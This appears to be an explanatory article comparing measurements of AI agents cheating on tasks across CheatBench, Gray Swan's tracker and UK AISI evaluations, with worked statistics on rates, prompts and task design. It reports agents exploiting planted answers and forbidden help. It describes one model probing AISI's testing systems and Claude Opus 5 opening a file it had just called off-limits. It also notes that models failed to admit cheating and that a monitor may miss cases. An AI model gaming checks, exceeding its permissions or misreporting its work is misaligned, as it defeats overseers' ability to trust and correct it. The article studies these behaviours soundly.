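| Creative writing | 0 | 5 | 35 | 100 |
| Drawing competition | 0 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Calculation without code | 10 | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| Protein design | 20 | 35 | 70 | 100 |
| Business reports and presentations | 0 | 100 | 55 | 40 |
| Chess and Go | 0 | 2 | 25 | 93 |
| Software repairs | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
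| Agreeing with the user (a different measure) | 10 | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| Average | 11 | 46 | 47 | 75 |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cheat at almost the same average rate, but on different kinds of task. Fable cheated in 90 percent of drawing competitions and Astra in none, while Astra cheated in every calculation task and Fable in fewer than half. A company choosing between them would need to weight the rates by its own mix of work. If 80 percent of its tasks were like the business reports and 20 percent like the board games, Fable's expected rate would be $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 2 = 80.4$ percent and Astra's 49 percent. With the proportions reversed, Fable's would be 21.6 percent and Astra's 31 percent.

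The highest and lowest rates come from few episodes. The board games consist of 30 chess and 20 Go positions, so 2 percent is probably one game. Early coverage, such as Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), put Fable's rate for games at 5 percent. If Fable cheated on all 20 business assignments, its true rate on such assignments is above 86 percent with 95 percent confidence. The same calculation gives an upper bound on a failure rate when no failures have been observed.

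The row on agreeing with the user comes from ordinary chat and measures how far a model shifts a probability estimate towards the user's stated opinion or financial interest, as a share of the largest possible shift. This is not a rate of cheating, so averaging it with the other rows is questionable. It also predicts the other rows poorly. Opus 5.5, Fable, Astra and Grok 4.7 all score between 9 and 11 on it, but their averages range from 11 to 78 percent.

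### When honest work cannot win

The difference between Fable's 2 percent and its 100 percent may be due less to the subject of the work than to whether honest effort can succeed. In the board games, the agent starts from a favourable position and can win by playing well. In the business assignments, the reviewing program gives its best verdict only to pages nearly identical to a deliverable that the agent is not supposed to read, so an original report fails however good it is.

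In several other categories, honest work cannot satisfy the checker or improve the ranking. The protein checker accepts only planted sequences, the jigsaw checker rejects the correct count, and every valid drawing stays in sixth place. Fable's cheating rate averages 60 percent across the five categories of this kind, compared with 18 percent across the three where honest work can succeed (games, software repairs and calculation). Whether honest work can succeed does not fully explain the cheating, since Fable rarely cheated in creative writing, where only a near copy of another candidate's piece could match it.

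Phan and colleagues wanted to study agents under difficulty, and took care to make success look possible. But a real client might have accepted Fable's first honest report, so Fable might cheat much less often in ordinary business work. Its good record in games also might not hold when it is losing.

Even within one kind of task, the wording of the prompt can greatly change how often models cheat. In a separate chess test, the original prompt told agents that the test measured their ability to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do on its own. Astra asked a chess engine for help in 90 percent of games and Fable in 30 percent. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to say that the test measured chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15 percent and zero. Each figure comes from 20 games.

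Impossible tasks also arise by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, once misconfigured a hacking exercise, which left it with no solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured hacking exercise to its pre-release tests. In a September 2026 assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, the company acknowledged that its earlier audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

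### Finding the shortcut and taking it

Impossible tasks may also explain some of the disagreement about whether more capable models cheat more. NIST, the US standards agency, cites tests in which more capable models generally cheated more often on impossible versions of programming benchmarks. AISI found no clear trend with capability among the models it tested and attributes the differences between them largely to training methods. Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which could be true even if they do not cheat more often.

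It helps to split the rate in two:

$$P(\text{cheat}) = P(\text{find the shortcut}) \times P(\text{take it} \mid \text{found}).$$

If an agent takes half the shortcuts it finds, finding 90 percent of them instead of 40 percent raises its cheating rate from 20 to 45 percent with no change in its willingness to cheat. On matched CheatBench tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models and acted on a smaller share of those they found, so better searching explains only part of the newer models' higher cheating rate. The older models were not consistently honest, however. GPT-5 cheated in 95 percent of photograph and writing tasks but only 5 percent of protein tasks.

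### A reminder, or different software

Phan and colleagues tested whether a short reminder at the end of the prompt would help. The table gives average scores over the ten categories, with chess as the only board game included.

| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| Told to do its own work | 79.6% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
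| Told not to cheat | 58.9% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% |

Without a reminder not to cheat, Astra and Fable appeared equally prone to cheating. With one, Astra almost stopped, but Fable still cheated in 60 percent of the mathematics tasks and half of the visual ones. Gemini cheated more when told to do its own work, mainly because its cheating rate on the business assignments rose from 40 to 100 percent.

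The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often it cheats. Most of the CheatBench figures come from runs with each developer's own software. Switching to a general-purpose alternative raised Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate over nine categories from 41.6 to 96.6 percent. The same switch barely changed Astra's average, which went from 51.7 to 49.2 percent, but its rate fell from 90 to 50 percent in mathematics and rose from 25 to 57.5 percent in board games.

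Agents that voiced suspicion that their honesty was being tested cheated in 74.6 percent of episodes, compared with 62.3 percent for other agents. Suspicion probably did not cause the extra cheating, because an agent that has found the bait has more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat.

Recognising that an action is wrong does not always stop an agent from taking it. In one protein task, after the checker had rejected seven designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission because using it would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in its next action.

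### Why the published rates do not combine

The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, with reward hacking among its 17 benchmarks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports from the company's results that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent). The published figures do not match exactly, because the launch statement gives a lower minimum, 0.7 percent, for a group of models that does not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

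AISI's rates fall in a much narrower range. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, each of the five models tried to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 percent of its 475 runs.

| | CheatBench | Gray Swan | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten categories, most with planted clues | 25 scenarios | Hacking exercises with a set scope and rules |
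| What counts | Trying to use help that the task implicitly or explicitly rules out | Exploiting weak objectives or scoring instead of completing the task | Acting outside the scope or breaking a stated rule |
| Models | Nine, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Includes the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Five, including the older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Range of rates | 11% to 78% | 0.8% to 62.8% | 7.8% to 14.1% |

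These three estimates measure different quantities, so averaging them would be a mistake. The gap between Fable 5.1's 46 percent on CheatBench and Fable 5.2's 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's tracker could reflect a better model, tasks that offer less temptation to cheat, or a narrower definition of cheating. For the few models that appear in both, a better model can't be the explanation. Opus 5.5 has a rate of 11 percent on CheatBench and 4.1 percent on the tracker. GPT-6 Astra has a rate of 47 percent on CheatBench and between 0.7 and 9.5 percent on the tracker. The same model's rate can therefore be at least about five times as high on one set of tasks as on another.

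The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. Opus 5.5 has the lowest CheatBench average of the nine agents, far below both OpenAI models tested. On Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI models take the first four places and Opus 5.5 is sixth, although some of those OpenAI models are newer.

Definitions of cheating can differ even within cybersecurity. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs on a hacking benchmark, or 3.4 percent. The paper itself also counts failed attempts and probing of the test infrastructure. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and succeeds in 400, 14 of them by cheating, and tries to cheat in another 60 that fail. The cheating rate would be 3.5 percent of successful runs but 7.4 percent of all runs.

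AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in the record of each run. This monitor may miss some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. Asking an agent about its work is therefore a poor substitute for checking what it did.

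### What 0.8 percent means over 100 tasks

If an agent cheats with probability 0.008 in each task, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident in 100 tasks is

$$1 - (1-0.008)^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

Even at the lowest of these rates, 4.1 percent, the chance of at least one incident over 100 tasks is about 98 percent. At 62.8 percent, the chance reaches 99 percent after five tasks. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

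The calculation assumes that every task is as tempting as the test scenarios. If only one task in ten is that tempting and the agent never cheats in the others, the chance of an incident across 100 tasks falls to about 8 percent.

It also assumes that the risk is the same in every kind of task, which the CheatBench results make doubtful. Suppose the agent cheats 20 percent of the time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 24. Its average is still $0.20/25 = 0.8$ percent, and a customer whose 100 tasks are a random mixture of all 25 kinds still has a 55 percent chance of at least one incident. But if 25 customers each use the agent for 100 tasks of a different kind, 24 of them will never see it cheat and the other should expect about 20 incidents.
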